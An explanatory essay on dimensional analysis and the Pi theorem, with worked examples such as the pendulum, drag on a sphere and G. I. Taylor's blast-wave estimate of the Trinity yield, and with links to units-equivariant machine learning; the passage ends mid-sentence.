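# Dimensional analysis as prior structure in physical models, and what it suggests for machine learning

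## What are units and dimensions, and why must a physical law respect them?

Dimensional analysis narrows down the possible forms of a physical law by looking at the kinds of quantity it relates, such as lengths, times, masses, and combinations of these like speeds and energies. It relies on the requirement that a correct law hold whether someone measures in metres or in feet, because people choose units and nature does not depend on the choice. Some of the basic ideas go back to Joseph Fourier in the early nineteenth century, and the principles were essentially in place by the 1920s, according to Sonin's *The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis* (2001). Engineers use the method to work out the forces on a full-size aircraft from tests on a small model, and it is also used in astrophysics, chemistry and biology. More recently, machine-learning researchers have built the same requirement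 into models that learn from data, hoping to get better predictions from fewer examples.

### Quantities, units and dimensions

A *quantity* is a measurable property, such as the length of a rod or the speed of a car. To measure it, we choose a standard example of the same property, called the *unit*, and find how many units the quantity equals. The value of a quantity is therefore a number times a unit. NIST's *SP 330*, the US text of the official description of the International System of Units (SI), gives the example of a particle whose speed can be written as either 25 metres per second or 90 kilometres per hour. Making the unit *n* times as large divides the number by *n*.

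Sonin says a property can be measured as a number of units only if there is a physical operation for deciding whether two samples are equal and another for adding them. Length can be measured this way because rods can be added by laying them end to end. Colour can't, because blue light added to blue light is still blue, so nobody can count how many standard blues make up a given blue.

The *dimension* of a quantity is its kind, which stays the same when the unit changes. Metres, feet and light-years are all units of length. Speed has the dimension length divided by time, and energy has the dimension mass times length squared divided by time squared, written ML²T⁻². The *base dimensions* are the independent ones from which all the others in a problem are built. The SI has seven (length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity), but mechanics needs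 only the first three.

JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, notes that quantities with the same dimension need not be of the same kind. Torque and energy, for example, are different kinds of quantity, but both have dimension ML²T⁻². The list of base dimensions is also partly a human choice. Sonin points out that one could treat area as a base quantity and measure floors in postage stamps. Experiments would then show that area equals length times width times a constant, in stamps per square metre. Measuring area in square metres sets that constant to one, and area is no longer a base dimension. A dimension is therefore best understood as a record of how a quantity's numerical value changes when the base units change.

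### Why metres and seconds do not add

Sonin, following the physicist Percy Bridgman, requires the ratio of any two samples of a physical quantity to stay the same when the base units change size. The sum of a length and a time fails this test. With lengths in metres, 3 metres plus 5 seconds and 2 metres plus 6 seconds both give 8. With lengths in centimetres, the first sum gives 305 and the second 206, although the lengths and times themselves are the same. The product of a length and a time passes the test. Switching from metres to centimetres changes 3 times 5 from 15 to 1,500, and it multiplies every other such product by 100 too, so their ratios stay the same.

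*Dimensional homogeneity* is the rule that both sides of an equation, and any terms added together in it, must have the same dimension. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards fully covariant machine learning* that if an equation had a length on the left and a time on the right, switching from seconds to years could make it false. Similarly, a person's mass in kilograms may happen to equal their height in inches, but we learn nothing about human bodies from this because the match depends on the units.

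The rule is weaker than it looks, though. Sonin imagines people who know no mechanics dropping objects in an evacuated chamber in Cambridge, Massachusetts. With distance *x* in metres and time *t* in seconds, all their data fit

$$x = 4.91\,t^2.$$

The fitted formula $x = 4.91\,t^2$, with $x$ in metres and $t$ in seconds, predicts every drop correctly, but it appears to equate a length with a squared time. In feet, the same data give $x = 16.1\,t^2$. The coefficient changes with the unit because it has dimensions: it is 4.91 metres per second squared, half the local acceleration of gravity. We can repair any correct fitted formula by giving each coefficient whatever dimension balances the equation. Homogeneity alone therefore never rules out a formula that fits the data. It restricts the formula only when we have a full list of the quantities, including constants, that the answer may depend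 on.

Exponentials, logarithms and sines need more care with units than products do. Koks (2017), in *Can you take the logarithm of a dimensioned quantity?*, takes the logarithm of a distance of 2 kilometres and gets about 0.69, but the same distance written as 2,000 metres gives about 7.6. Changing from kilometres to metres adds 6.9 to every logarithm, so the differences between logarithms stay the same. For an exponential or a sine, no single conversion factor or shift accounts for the change of units. The argument of each function should therefore be *dimensionless*, meaning a pure number in which all units cancel. For example, air pressure over much of the United States falls with altitude *z* roughly as $e^{-0.00012z}$ when *z* is in metres. The coefficient is 0.00012 per metre, so its product with an altitude has no units.

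Textbooks often justify the rule by writing the sine as a power series, $z - z^3/3! + z^5/5! - \dots$. An online physics text from Oregon State University, for example, argues that if *z* were a length, the series would add a length to a length cubed. *Can One Take the Logarithm or the Sine of a Dimensioned Quantity* (Matta, Massa and colleagues, 2010) accepts the rule but calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy. In a full Taylor series, each power of *z* is multiplied by a derivative with a compensating dimension, so the terms do match. The paper instead bases the rule on what the functions mean: a sine is a ratio of two lengths, and a logarithm is an exponent. The objection seems a little harsh, because the coefficients in the sine's own series are pure numbers, so its terms really would have different dimensions. Koks comes close to saying this when he points out that anyone who lets the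 derivatives have dimensions must give up the fact that the exponential function is its own derivative.

Dimensional analysis has to measure temperature in kelvins or on another scale that starts at absolute zero. Converting kelvins to degrees Celsius requires subtracting 273.15 rather than multiplying by a factor, so it does not preserve ratios. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the ratio in kelvins is about 1.04.

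### A change of units as a symmetry

Suppose someone replaces each base unit *j* with one that is $g_j$ times as large. If a quantity has the exponents $u_1, \dots, u_k$ in the *k* base dimensions, its numerical value *x* becomes

$$x' = g_1^{-u_1}\, g_2^{-u_2} \cdots g_k^{-u_k}\; x.$$

The minus signs are there because larger units give smaller numbers. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, work through an energy of 2.9 joules. A joule is one kg m²/s², so the exponents are 1 for mass, 2 for length and −2 for time. Going from kilograms to grams makes the mass unit 0.001 times as large, going from metres to centimetres makes the length unit 0.01 times as large, and the second stays as it was:

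$$2.9 \times (0.001)^{-1} \times (0.01)^{-2} \times 1^{2} = 2.9 \times 1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 2.9 \times 10^7.$$

So 2.9 joules is 2.9 × 10⁷ g cm²/s².

Conversion factors are powers of the scale factors because no system of units is privileged. Botta and Jansson start from this premise in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (2026). It implies that the conversion factor can depend only on how much the units change, not on the original units. Doubling the length unit and then tripling it must therefore have the same effect as making it six times as large. If $\varphi(a)$ is the conversion factor for a change by *a*, then $\varphi(ab) = \varphi(a)\varphi(b)$, and the only well-behaved functions with that property are powers.

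One change of units followed by another is also a change of units, and any change of units can be undone. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with these two properties a *symmetry group* when some law or function respects all of them. The *rescaling group* consists of all changes in the sizes of the base units, and each member is a list of positive numbers, one per base unit. Baez (2006), in *Dimensional Analysis and Coordinate Systems*, credits the mathematician Terence Tao with comparing systems of units to systems of coordinates, since both are arbitrary choices that let people describe reality with numbers.

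Changing units changes only the description of a system, so this symmetry needs no experimental support. A biologist can switch from nanometres to inches without testing whether a protein still folds the same way, but would need an experiment to find out whether it folds the same way in every orientation, since gravity might make a difference. Villar and colleagues call symmetries of description *passive* and symmetries of the world *active*, and they stress that the passive ones are exact.

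Botta and Jansson use the example of a sheet of paper 20 centimetres wide and 30 high. In metres, the pair (20, 30) becomes (0.2, 0.3), and other units of length give other pairs. All the pairs that one can reach by changing units form the *orbit* of (20, 30). On a graph, they lie along a ray from the origin.

- The ratio of height to width is 3/2 at every point of the orbit. A function is *invariant* if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, so an invariant function is constant on each orbit.
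- The area is 600 in square centimetres and 0.06 in square metres. It changes, but by the right conversion factor, 1/10,000. A function is *equivariant* if its output transforms to match its input.
- Height plus area is neither. It goes from 630 to 0.36, a drop by a factor of 1,750. For a sheet 10 centimetres by 20 it goes from 220 to 0.22, a drop by a factor of 1,000. No conversion factor covers both sheets.

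A function *f* is equivariant (physicists often say "covariant") if $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$ for every transformation *g* in the group and every input *x*. Invariance is the special case in which *g* leaves the output unchanged. *Units equivariance* is equivariance under the rescaling group. *Dimensionless machine learning* illustrates this with a function that predicts an energy and a time from three inputs: a mass, a length and an acceleration. Suppose we make the unit of time one fifth as long. The numbers for mass and length stay the same and the number for the acceleration shrinks by a factor of 25, so the predicted time must grow by a factor of 5 and the predicted energy must shrink by a factor of 25.

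In *Dimensional Analysis via Group Actions*, Tenka considers a ball of mass *m* on an ideal spring of stiffness *k*, released from rest at a distance *L* from equilibrium. Stiffness has the dimension MT⁻². Whatever the values of *m*, *L* and *k*, we can choose units of mass, length and time that make all three equal to 1, so all such springs lie on a single orbit. If *P* is the period of oscillation, then $P^2k/m$ is dimensionless, so it is constant on that orbit and has the same value for every ideal spring. This reduces an unknown function of three variables to one unknown number, which solving the equation of motion shows to be $4\pi^2$. The argument also relies on Newton's law, which guarantees that the period depends only on *m*, *L* and *k*.

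### Learning a law from examples

Without an equation for a process, one can still measure it many times and fit a function, such as a polynomial or a neural network, to the results. Machine learning calls this *regression*. Each training example pairs an input with its measured output, and the fitted function predicts the output from the input. *Generalisation* is how well the function predicts outputs for inputs that were not among the training examples. An ordinary test draws these new inputs from the same range as the training data, while an *out-of-distribution test* draws them from a different range or distribution. For example, a function trained on falls of up to two seconds might be tested on a fall of ten seconds.

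Infinitely many curves fit the data up to two seconds but differ afterwards, so the data alone can't determine which one to choose. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method favor some functions over others before it is given any data, such as a built-in preference for smooth curves. It strongly affects *sample complexity*, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error.

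Suppose an output depends on six variables and we want to try ten values of each. That makes 10⁶ combinations, which would take almost two years to test at one experiment a minute, day and night. If we knew that the output was a linear function of the six variables, seven exact and well-chosen measurements would be enough to determine it. But a wrong bias does harm, and most laws are not linear. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so a straight line fitted to the first two seconds will be badly wrong at ten.

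Independence of units is an attractive bias because every physical law satisfies it. Botta and Jansson estimate the possible saving by counting the points in a grid with *N* values per input variable. If *k* of the *k* + *m* input variables have independent dimensions, the Pi theorem (the central result of dimensional analysis) reduces the number of points from $N^{k+m}$ to $N^m$. With *N* = 10 and six variables, three of them with independent dimensions, the grid shrinks from a million points to a thousand. This probably overstates the saving, since any learner that assumes some smoothness needs far fewer points than a full grid.

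Units equivariance may also help a model predict outside its training range. Suppose the distance an object falls depends only on the time *t* and the acceleration of gravity *g*. The only product of powers of *t* and *g* that has the dimension of length is $gt^2$, so a units-equivariant model only has to learn the factor of one half. If it learns that factor from short falls, it will also predict long ones correctly. Most problems have more variables and leave more to learn.

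## How do units turn a list of variables into a formula?

Suppose we know which variables a quantity depends on, but not how it depends on them. The formula has to work in any units, which rules out most candidates. The *Pi theorem* lets us rewrite the formula using only *n* − *r* dimensionless numbers, where *n* is the number of variables, including the quantity itself, and *r* is the number of independent dimensions among them. Each dimensionless number is a product of powers of the variables.

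When the aim is to predict one quantity *q* from inputs $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the version that Hardtke (2019), in *On Buckingham's Π-Theorem*, states and proves is more convenient:

$$q = p_1^{y_1} \cdots p_m^{y_m}\; G(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k).$$

The product in front has the same dimension as *q*, and the $\pi$'s are the independent dimensionless numbers we can make from the inputs alone. If there are none, *G* is a constant. Units determine the exponents $y_i$ and the number of arguments *k*. The value of the constant, or the shape of *G*, has to come from measurement or from a theory of the process.

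The theorem took most of a century to reach this form. Euler and Fourier knew that the terms of a physical formula must match in dimension, but according to Debongnie (2016), in *Sur le théorème de Vaschy-Buckingham*, Lord Rayleigh and Joseph Bertrand first developed the rule into a working tool, almost simultaneously, in the late 1870s. In 1892 the French scientist A. Vaschy was apparently the first to assert that every relation between physical quantities reduces to one between dimensionless numbers. A. Federman and D. Riabouchinsky published essentially the same result in 1911. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, published his version in 1914 and wrote the dimensionless numbers as $\pi$, which gave the theorem its name. NIST reports that his paper is the most cited of all those published that year. Görtler (1975), in *Zur Geschichte des Π-Theorems*, complained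 that textbooks had completely forgotten a mathematician's fundamental work of 1911.

### The proof

On a graph of width and height, a change of units moves the point for the sheet of paper from the previous section along a ray from the origin. Sheets with other proportions lie on other rays. If we plot the logarithms of width and height instead, the rays become parallel lines at 45 degrees, because a change of units adds the same amount to both logarithms. An invariant function is constant along each line, so it can depend only on which line the sheet is on. The difference between the two logarithms, which is the logarithm of the ratio of height to width, identifies the line.

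The general proof does the same thing with *n* variables and several base units. Let $a_{ji}$ be the exponent of base dimension *j* in the variable $x_i$. If each base unit *j* becomes $g_j$ times as large, and we write $s_j = -\log g_j$, the conversion rule from the previous section becomes

$$\log x_i' = \log x_i + a_{1i}\, s_1 + a_{2i}\, s_2 + \dots + a_{ki}\, s_k.$$

Changing units shifts the logarithm of each variable by a fixed amount, whatever the variable's value. Logarithms require positive numbers, but changing units never changes a sign, so we can treat negative values separately. *Species of structure and physical dimensions* (2024) makes this step rigorous by treating positive quantities as an *affine space*, where we can shift points but no point is the natural origin, so choosing units is like choosing an origin.

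We collect the exponents in the *dimensional matrix* *A*, which has one row for each base dimension and one column for each variable. Row *j* lists how far each logarithm moves when $s_j$ increases by 1, so the possible shifts are the combinations of the rows. The *rank* *r* is the number of independent rows, which are those left after we discard, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others. The shifts therefore span *r* dimensions.

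The rank often equals the number of base dimensions, but not always. Villar and colleagues give the example of three velocities. Length and time both appear in their dimensions, but always as length divided by time, so the time row is the length row times −1. The rank is 1, and there are two independent dimensionless numbers, such as the ratios of the second and third velocities to the first. Subtracting the two base dimensions from the three variables would have given only one. Buckingham's rule subtracts the number of base units, and Brand, in *The Pi Theorem of Dimensional Analysis*, notes that this is useful in practice but not strictly correct.

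Now we look for products $x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2} \cdots x_n^{c_n}$ that stay the same under every change of units. The logarithm of such a product is $c_1 \log x_1 + \dots + c_n \log x_n$. Increasing $s_j$ by 1 adds $a_{j1}c_1 + \dots + a_{jn}c_n$ to it, so this sum has to be zero for every row. In matrix notation,

$$A\,c = 0.$$

The solutions *c* form the *null space* of *A*. With *n* unknown exponents and *r* independent equations, there are *n* − *r* independent solutions, each of which gives a dimensionless number.

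We still have to show that an invariant function can't depend on anything else. Every vector *c* in the null space satisfies *Ac* = 0, so it is perpendicular to every row of *A*. The rows span *r* dimensions and the null space has *n* − *r*, so together they span all *n*. We can therefore write any point in the space of logarithms as a combination of rows plus a vector in the null space. Changing units can shift the point by any combination of rows, so some choice of units makes the first part zero. An invariant function has the same value before and after this change, so it depends only on the second part. The *n* − *r* dimensionless numbers determine that part, and therefore the function's value, which proves the theorem.

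Valorani (2026), in *The Algebra of Units*, interprets the count as dividing the *n* apparent variables into *n* − *r* directions with physical content and *r* directions that reflect only the choice of units. The proof needs no calculus. Brand notes that Buckingham's own proof covered only functions that can be written as power series, a restriction the problem does not require.

If the output has a dimension, we first divide it by a product of powers of the inputs that has the same dimension. The quotient is invariant, so the theorem applies to it. Sometimes no such product exists. For example, no combination of lengths and masses has the dimension of time. Changing the unit of time would then change the output's number but none of the inputs' numbers, so no formula could be right in both systems of units unless the output was always zero. The lack of a suitable product is therefore a sign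 that the list of inputs is missing something.

Hardtke also proves a version of the Pi theorem for functions that respect changes of units only approximately. Suppose, for example, that after any change of units, the function's output is within 1% of what exact conversion would give. If the exponents $y_i$ balance the dimensions exactly, then the theorem's formula also matches the function to within 1%.

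### A pendulum, where only a constant is left

A small weight of mass *m* hangs from a light string of length *l* and swings through a small angle under gravity, whose acceleration is *g*. We want its period *P*. The dimensional matrix is:

| | *P* | *m* | *l* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| length | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| time | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

None of the three rows is a combination of the others, so the rank is 3, and four variables give 4 − 3 = 1 dimensionless number. To find it, we require $P^{c_1} m^{c_2} l^{c_3} g^{c_4}$ to have no dimension. Each row gives one equation:

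$$c_2 = 0, \qquad c_3 + c_4 = 0, \qquad c_1 - 2c_4 = 0.$$

Taking $c_4 = 1$ gives $c_1 = 2$ and $c_3 = -1$, so the dimensionless number is $gP^2/l$. Any other choice of $c_4$ gives a power of the same number. Since we can't make a dimensionless number from *m*, *l* and *g* alone, $gP^2/l$ has nothing left to depend on and must be the same for every such pendulum. Therefore

$$P = C\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}.$$

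The mass drops out because no other variable on the list has units that could cancel it. We also know, without solving any equation of motion, that making the string four times as long doubles the period, and that the period would be about 2.5 times as long on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong.

Units can't determine the constant *C*, but we can find it by timing a single pendulum. If the string is one metre long and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, the period is about 2.006 seconds, so *C* is about 6.28. We can also solve Newton's equation for small swings, which gives *C* as exactly $2\pi$.

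The restriction to small swings matters because an angle is a ratio of two lengths and so has no dimension. If the period depends on the largest angle $\theta$ of the swing, the constant becomes an unknown function: $P = \sqrt{l/g}\;G(\theta)$. For small angles, $G$ is close to $2\pi$, but mechanics gives a period about 18% longer for a pendulum that starts from the horizontal. Dimensional analysis can't determine when an angle is small enough to ignore.

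Hardtke works through another case in which a dimensionless ratio remains. Two weights hang from the ends of a string over a frictionless pulley, both at height *h*, and the heavier one falls to the ground. Its speed *v* on landing can depend on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, on *h* and on *g*. The units give

$$v = \sqrt{gh}\; G\!\left(\frac{m_1}{m_2}\right).$$

So doubling both masses doesn't change the speed, and quadrupling the height doubles it. Conservation of energy gives $G(z) = \sqrt{2|z-1|/(z+1)}$. Someone who didn't know about energy could plot the same curve by measuring the speed for different pairs of weights released from the same height.

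### Drag on a sphere, where a curve is left

No simple theory covers all speeds for a sphere moving steadily through a fluid. To find the drag force *F*, we assume that it depends on the sphere's diameter *D*, its speed *v*, and the fluid's density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$. Viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists when neighbouring layers slide past each other, and it has the dimension ML⁻¹T⁻¹.

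| | *F* | *D* | *v* | $\rho$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| length | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| time | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rank is again 3, so there are 5 − 3 = 2 dimensionless numbers. The null space now has two dimensions, which lets us choose two of the exponents freely. If we set the exponent of *F* to 1 and that of $\mu$ to 0, the mass row makes the exponent of $\rho$ equal to −1, the time row makes that of *v* equal to −2, and the length row makes that of *D* equal to −2. If we set the exponent of *F* to 0 and that of $\mu$ to −1, the other three are all 1. The two numbers are

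$$\frac{F}{\rho v^2 D^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{\rho v D}{\mu}.$$

The second one is the *Reynolds number*, which compares the effects of the fluid's inertia with those of its viscosity. Other choices of the free exponents would give other, equally valid pairs. Only the first number contains the force, so the law must be

$$F = \rho v^2 D^2\, f(\mathrm{Re}).$$

Brand's version of the proof makes it clearer what *f* is. We can choose units in which the density, speed and diameter all equal 1, as with the spring in the previous section. The viscosity is then 1/Re, and the force is $F/(\rho v^2 D^2)$. So *f* is the original function of four inputs with three of them set to 1, and measuring how it varies with the remaining input is enough to determine the original function for all values of the four.

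This saves many experiments. Trying ten values of each of the four inputs would take 10⁴ = 10,000 runs and require fluids that differ in density but not in viscosity, which are hard to find. With the Pi theorem, we need only ten runs, one for each of ten values of the Reynolds number. We could use one sphere in one tank at ten speeds, although covering the range from a dust grain to a cannonball would take several sizes and fluids. Further runs would test the assumptions. Results from oil, water and air should all fall on the same curve, and if they don't, we have probably left out a variable.

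Engineers can also use the formula to test small models in place of large objects. Suppose we want the drag on a sphere one metre across in air moving at 3 metres per second. The ratio $\mu/\rho$ is about 15 times as large for air as for water, so a 10-centimetre sphere in water moving at 2 metres per second has the same Reynolds number, about 200,000, and therefore the same value of *f*. Since $\rho v^2 D^2$ is about 3.7 times as large for the small sphere, we divide the force on it by 3.7 to get the force on the large one.

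For very slow motion, the curve can be derived from theory. Stokes's formula, $F = 3\pi\mu v D$, corresponds to $f = 3\pi/\mathrm{Re}$. At higher speeds the flow becomes too complicated for such a formula, so engineers rely on measured values.

Every extra variable that brings no new independent dimension adds an argument to the unknown function. Hanche-Olsen (2004), in *Buckingham's pi-theorem*, considers the pressure needed to push a fluid through a long, rough pipe. The inputs are the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, the pipe's diameter, and the average size *e* of the bumps on its inner surface. The pressure drop per metre, multiplied by $D/(\rho v^2)$, is a function of the Reynolds number and the relative roughness *e*/*D*. Testing ten values of each of these two arguments would take 100 runs, compared with 100,000 for ten values of each of the five inputs. The answer is a family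 of curves, one for each relative roughness, instead of a single curve.

### Taylor's blast wave

The most famous use of dimensional analysis is the British physicist G. I. Taylor's estimate of the energy released by Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, which the United States carried out in New Mexico in July 1945. The usual classroom story, in which Taylor worked out the secret yield from published photographs using dimensional analysis alone, has the correct formula but leaves out most of what he did.

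An explosion releases energy *E* at a point, and after a time *t* the shock wave has reached radius *R* in air whose undisturbed density is $\rho$. With these four variables and a rank of 3, there is only one dimensionless number. Díaz (2020), in *Explosion analysis from images*, writes $R = C\,E^a \rho^b t^c$ and compares dimensions. Energy has the dimension ML²T⁻² and density ML⁻³, so the mass, length and time exponents give

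$$a + b = 0, \qquad 2a - 3b = 1, \qquad -2a + c = 0.$$

The first equation gives $b = -a$. The second then becomes $5a = 1$, so $a = 1/5$ and $b = -1/5$, and the third gives $c = 2/5$. The result is

$$R = C\left(\frac{E t^2}{\rho}\right)^{1/5}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad E = \frac{\rho R^5}{C^5 t^2}.$$

The list leaves out the pressure of the surrounding air, $p_0$. Including it would add the dimensionless number $p_0R^3/E$ and turn *C* into an unknown function of that number. The physics, rather than the units, justifies leaving it out. For Trinity at 0.025 seconds, $p_0R^3/E$ was only about 0.003. Taylor neglected the outside pressure in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* because the pressure in the shock was so much greater. He warned that the analysis stops being accurate once the shock falls to about 10 atmospheres. By his formula, the shock was still at about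 50 atmospheres when its radius was 130 metres.

Suppose we read a radius of about 140 metres off the photograph taken at 0.025 seconds, and take the density of air as 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre. If we simply set *C* to 1, we get

$$E = \frac{1.25 \times 140^5}{0.025^2} \approx 1.08 \times 10^{14}\ \text{joules},$$

which is about 26 kilotons of TNT. With the value that Taylor calculated, $C = 1.03$, the estimate falls to about 22 kilotons. But Taylor's own table, in the second part of the paper, gives a radius of 130 metres at that moment, and this reduces the estimate to about 15 kilotons. The radius enters as a fifth power, so a difference of less than 8% in the radius changes the energy by 45%. Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, measured the photographs again with modern software and ran into the same problem. At 3.53 milliseconds, their radius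 differed from Taylor's by only 2.3 metres, yet the yields differed by about 3,000 tons.

Díaz stresses that a single pair of *R* and *t* will always produce some value of *E*, even if the formula is wrong. Taylor used 25 pairs from multiple photographs and plotted $\tfrac{5}{2}\log R$ against $\log t$, which should give a straight line with slope 1 if the formula is right. The points lie very close to such a line. Between 0.24 and 62 milliseconds, a 258-fold increase in time, the radius grows from 19.9 to 185 metres, a factor of 9.3. The formula predicts a factor of $258^{2/5}$, or 9.2. This is good evidence that the list of variables was adequate over that range. From the line as a whole, Taylor estimated the yield at 16.8 kilotons.

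According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official yield rose from 18.6 kilotons in 1945 to 21 in 1963. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from the radioactive products in 13 samples of the glassy material left by the explosion. Taylor's estimate is 80% of the 1963 figure and about two thirds of the 2021 one. Part of the gap is expected because Taylor's figure excludes energy that escaped from the fireball as radiation. The estimate of 22 kilotons from a radius of 140 metres is closer to both figures only because a radius larger than Taylor's happens to make up for energy that the method doesn't count.

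### Where the blast-wave constant came from

Taylor calculated *C* in 1941, four years before the test, after hearing that a fission bomb might be possible. He started from the equations for gas flow and assumed that the pattern of pressure, density and speed behind the shock keeps its shape as it expands. This reduced the equations in distance and time to equations in one variable, the distance from the centre as a fraction of *R*. The laws for gas crossing a strong shock gave the values at the outer edge. He worked inwards from there numerically in steps of 0.02, as far as half the radius, and noticed that the solution was settling into a simple form. He then added the kinetic energy (about 22% of the total) and the heat to get the relation between *E* and the speed of expansion, which gave *C*.

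Mone and Seshadri emphasise that Taylor obtained the whole formula this way, not from dimensional analysis. They recalculated the factor $1/C^5$ with modern numerical methods and got 0.852, compared with Taylor's 0.856. According to some accounts, Taylor found the constant by setting off small explosions. Díaz suspects this story came from a note Taylor added in 1949, in which he compared his theory with pressure measurements from ordinary explosives.

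The constant also depends on how air behaves when heated. Taylor described this with $\gamma$, the ratio of air's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume. It is a pure number, so dimensional analysis puts no limit on its influence. It is 1.4 for air at room temperature, but at the temperatures of the fireball nobody knew its effective value:

| Assumed $\gamma$ | $1/C^5$ | *C* | Yield (kilotons) |
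|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.727 | 0.90 | 34.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.167 | 0.97 | 22.9 |
| 1.4 | 0.856 | 1.03 | 16.8 |
| 1.667 | 0.487 | 1.15 | 9.5 |

This matters little when calculating the radius from a known energy, because *C* stays between 0.90 and 1.15, but the energy calculated from a known radius varies by a factor of 3.6. Taylor preferred $\gamma = 1.4$. He reasoned that very hot air absorbs energy in molecular vibrations, which lowers $\gamma$, while radiation from the centre raises its apparent value, and that the two effects might cancel. The straight line in his plot gave this some support, because it suggested that the effective $\gamma$ stayed constant as the fireball grew and cooled, but it couldn't show that the constant value was 1.4. Taylor also gave an estimate of 23.7 kilotons, which ignored radiation and used a value of $\gamma$ suited to the temperature at 100 metres. He thought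 it was probably too high, although it is closer to the modern figure.

The ground causes a similar difficulty. The bomb went off only 30 metres up, so the photographs show a hemisphere. In the second part of the paper, Taylor assumed that the ground absorbed most of the energy that struck it. If the ground had reflected all of it, all the energy would have gone into the visible half, and the same photographs would imply half the yield. Dimensional analysis can't determine this factor of two because it has no units.

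Díaz applied the same formula to the explosion in the port of Beirut in August 2020, using 26 measurements of the fireball from four videos posted online. The measurements again followed the predicted line for about the first 200 milliseconds, even though a warehouse of ammonium nitrate is far from a point source and releases its energy more slowly than a nuclear bomb. The estimated yield was 0.6 ± 0.3 kilotons, consistent with estimates from other methods.

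Díaz also points out that the classroom version of the Trinity calculation works only because *C* happens to be close to 1. Constants in physical formulas are often neither very large nor very small, and physicists regularly set them to 1 for a rough estimate, but the Pi theorem doesn't guarantee that a constant will be of moderate size. Setting the pendulum's constant to 1 would make the calculated period more than six times too short.

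## How much physics must be known before units help?

Rayleigh (1915) complained in *Nature* that physicists often did elaborate experiments and presented the results as new laws, when dimensional analysis could have predicted them in a few minutes. One of his examples is that the period of a tuning fork is proportional to its size. It is puzzling that dimensional analysis can predict this, because people choose the units, and a tuning fork vibrates the same way whatever they choose.

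In a letter to Rayleigh that November, Buckingham wrote that physics is needed "only at the start", when we choose the variables, and that everything afterwards is logic (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Metaphysics and Convention in Dimensional Analysis, 1914-1917*). For the tuning fork, the physics is the claim that the period depends only on the fork's size and shape and on the density and stiffness of the metal. If that claim is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, however carefully we handle the units.

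### From one drop to another

Bridgman (1922), in *Dimensional Analysis*, considers a drop of liquid, free of gravity, that wobbles between a round and an elongated shape. He assumes that the period *t* depends only on the drop's radius *r*, its density *d* and its surface tension *s*, which has the dimension MT⁻². The method of the previous section then gives

$$t = C\sqrt{\frac{d\,r^3}{s}}.$$

So a drop with four times the radius should take eight times as long. We can get the same result directly from a change of units, which makes it easier to see where the physics enters. Suppose a water drop with a radius of 1 centimetre takes 0.26 seconds to oscillate once. We now make the unit of length 1/4 as large, the unit of mass 1/64 as large and the unit of time 1/8 as large. The radius becomes 4 and the period becomes about 2.1. The numbers for density and surface tension stay the same, because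 the changes cancel. This is a passive change, meaning that we have only changed how we describe the drop.

Next we describe a second drop of water, with a radius of 4 centimetres, in the original units. Its radius, density and surface tension have the same numerical values as the small drop's had in the new units. If the period depends on nothing else, these values must give the same number for the period, so the large drop takes about 2.1 seconds. This is an active change, because we have moved to a different physical system. Unlike the passive change, which was purely a convention, it relies on the assumption that the period depends on nothing else.

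This can go wrong if viscosity affects the period. In the new units, the number for the small drop's viscosity doubles, but the large drop is ordinary water, whose viscosity is unchanged. The two drops then don't match, and the large one need not take eight times as long. For an exact match, the large drop would have to be made of a liquid twice as viscous as water.

### Finding a complete list

Bridgman imagines a critic who objects that surface tension comes from forces between atoms, so a drop's period of oscillation must depend on the atoms as well. He replies that the atomic forces matter only through the surface tension they produce. Two drops with the same radius, density and surface tension have the same period even if their atoms are very different. A list of variables is therefore *complete* if nothing else makes a difference once those variables are fixed, even if it leaves out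 some things that influence the result.

The critic then asks how anyone knew in advance that viscosity and compressibility could be left out. Bridgman admits that this takes experience or knowledge of the equations of fluid flow, and that both matter under some conditions. Adding a viscosity $\eta$ to the list gives the dimensionless number $\eta/\sqrt{s\,d\,r}$, which helps us judge whether viscosity matters. It is about 0.001 for a one-centimetre drop of water, so we can probably ignore viscosity. For honey it is around 10, and the drop would ooze back into a sphere without oscillating.

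Wentworth's essay *Science in a High-Dimensional World* describes how someone without this experience might find a complete list. Early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope can't rule out the phase of the moon, a curse on the hill or the footsteps of foxes in the woods. So they standardise the sled, the surface, the angle and whatever else they can, until the speed comes out the same every time. If this takes a dozen variables, then everything that varied between the runs is irrelevant once those dozen are fixed, including billions of things nobody thought of. Similarly, if the dozen variables predict the speed to within 1%, everything else together can affect only the remaining 1%.

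As Wentworth points out, this test can't detect a variable that happened to stay constant. If every run took place at ordinary air pressure, the scientists won't learn whether air pressure matters. Repeating the experiment elsewhere may reveal the problem. If it doesn't, Wentworth argues, the variable is probably also constant wherever people use sleds, so the results will still work in practice. This is less reassuring for dimensional analysis, because some constant quantities have units.

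### Constants that nobody can vary

Bridgman's next example is a pair of bodies that circle each other in empty space under their own gravity. With the same two masses at the same distance, the time for one revolution is always the same, whatever the bodies are made of. So the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance *r* pass the test of reproducibility. But no combination of masses and lengths has the dimension of time. The list lacks the gravitational constant *G*, which has the dimension L³M⁻¹T⁻². No experimenter can vary *G*, but its number changes with the units, so it has to be on the list. Including it gives

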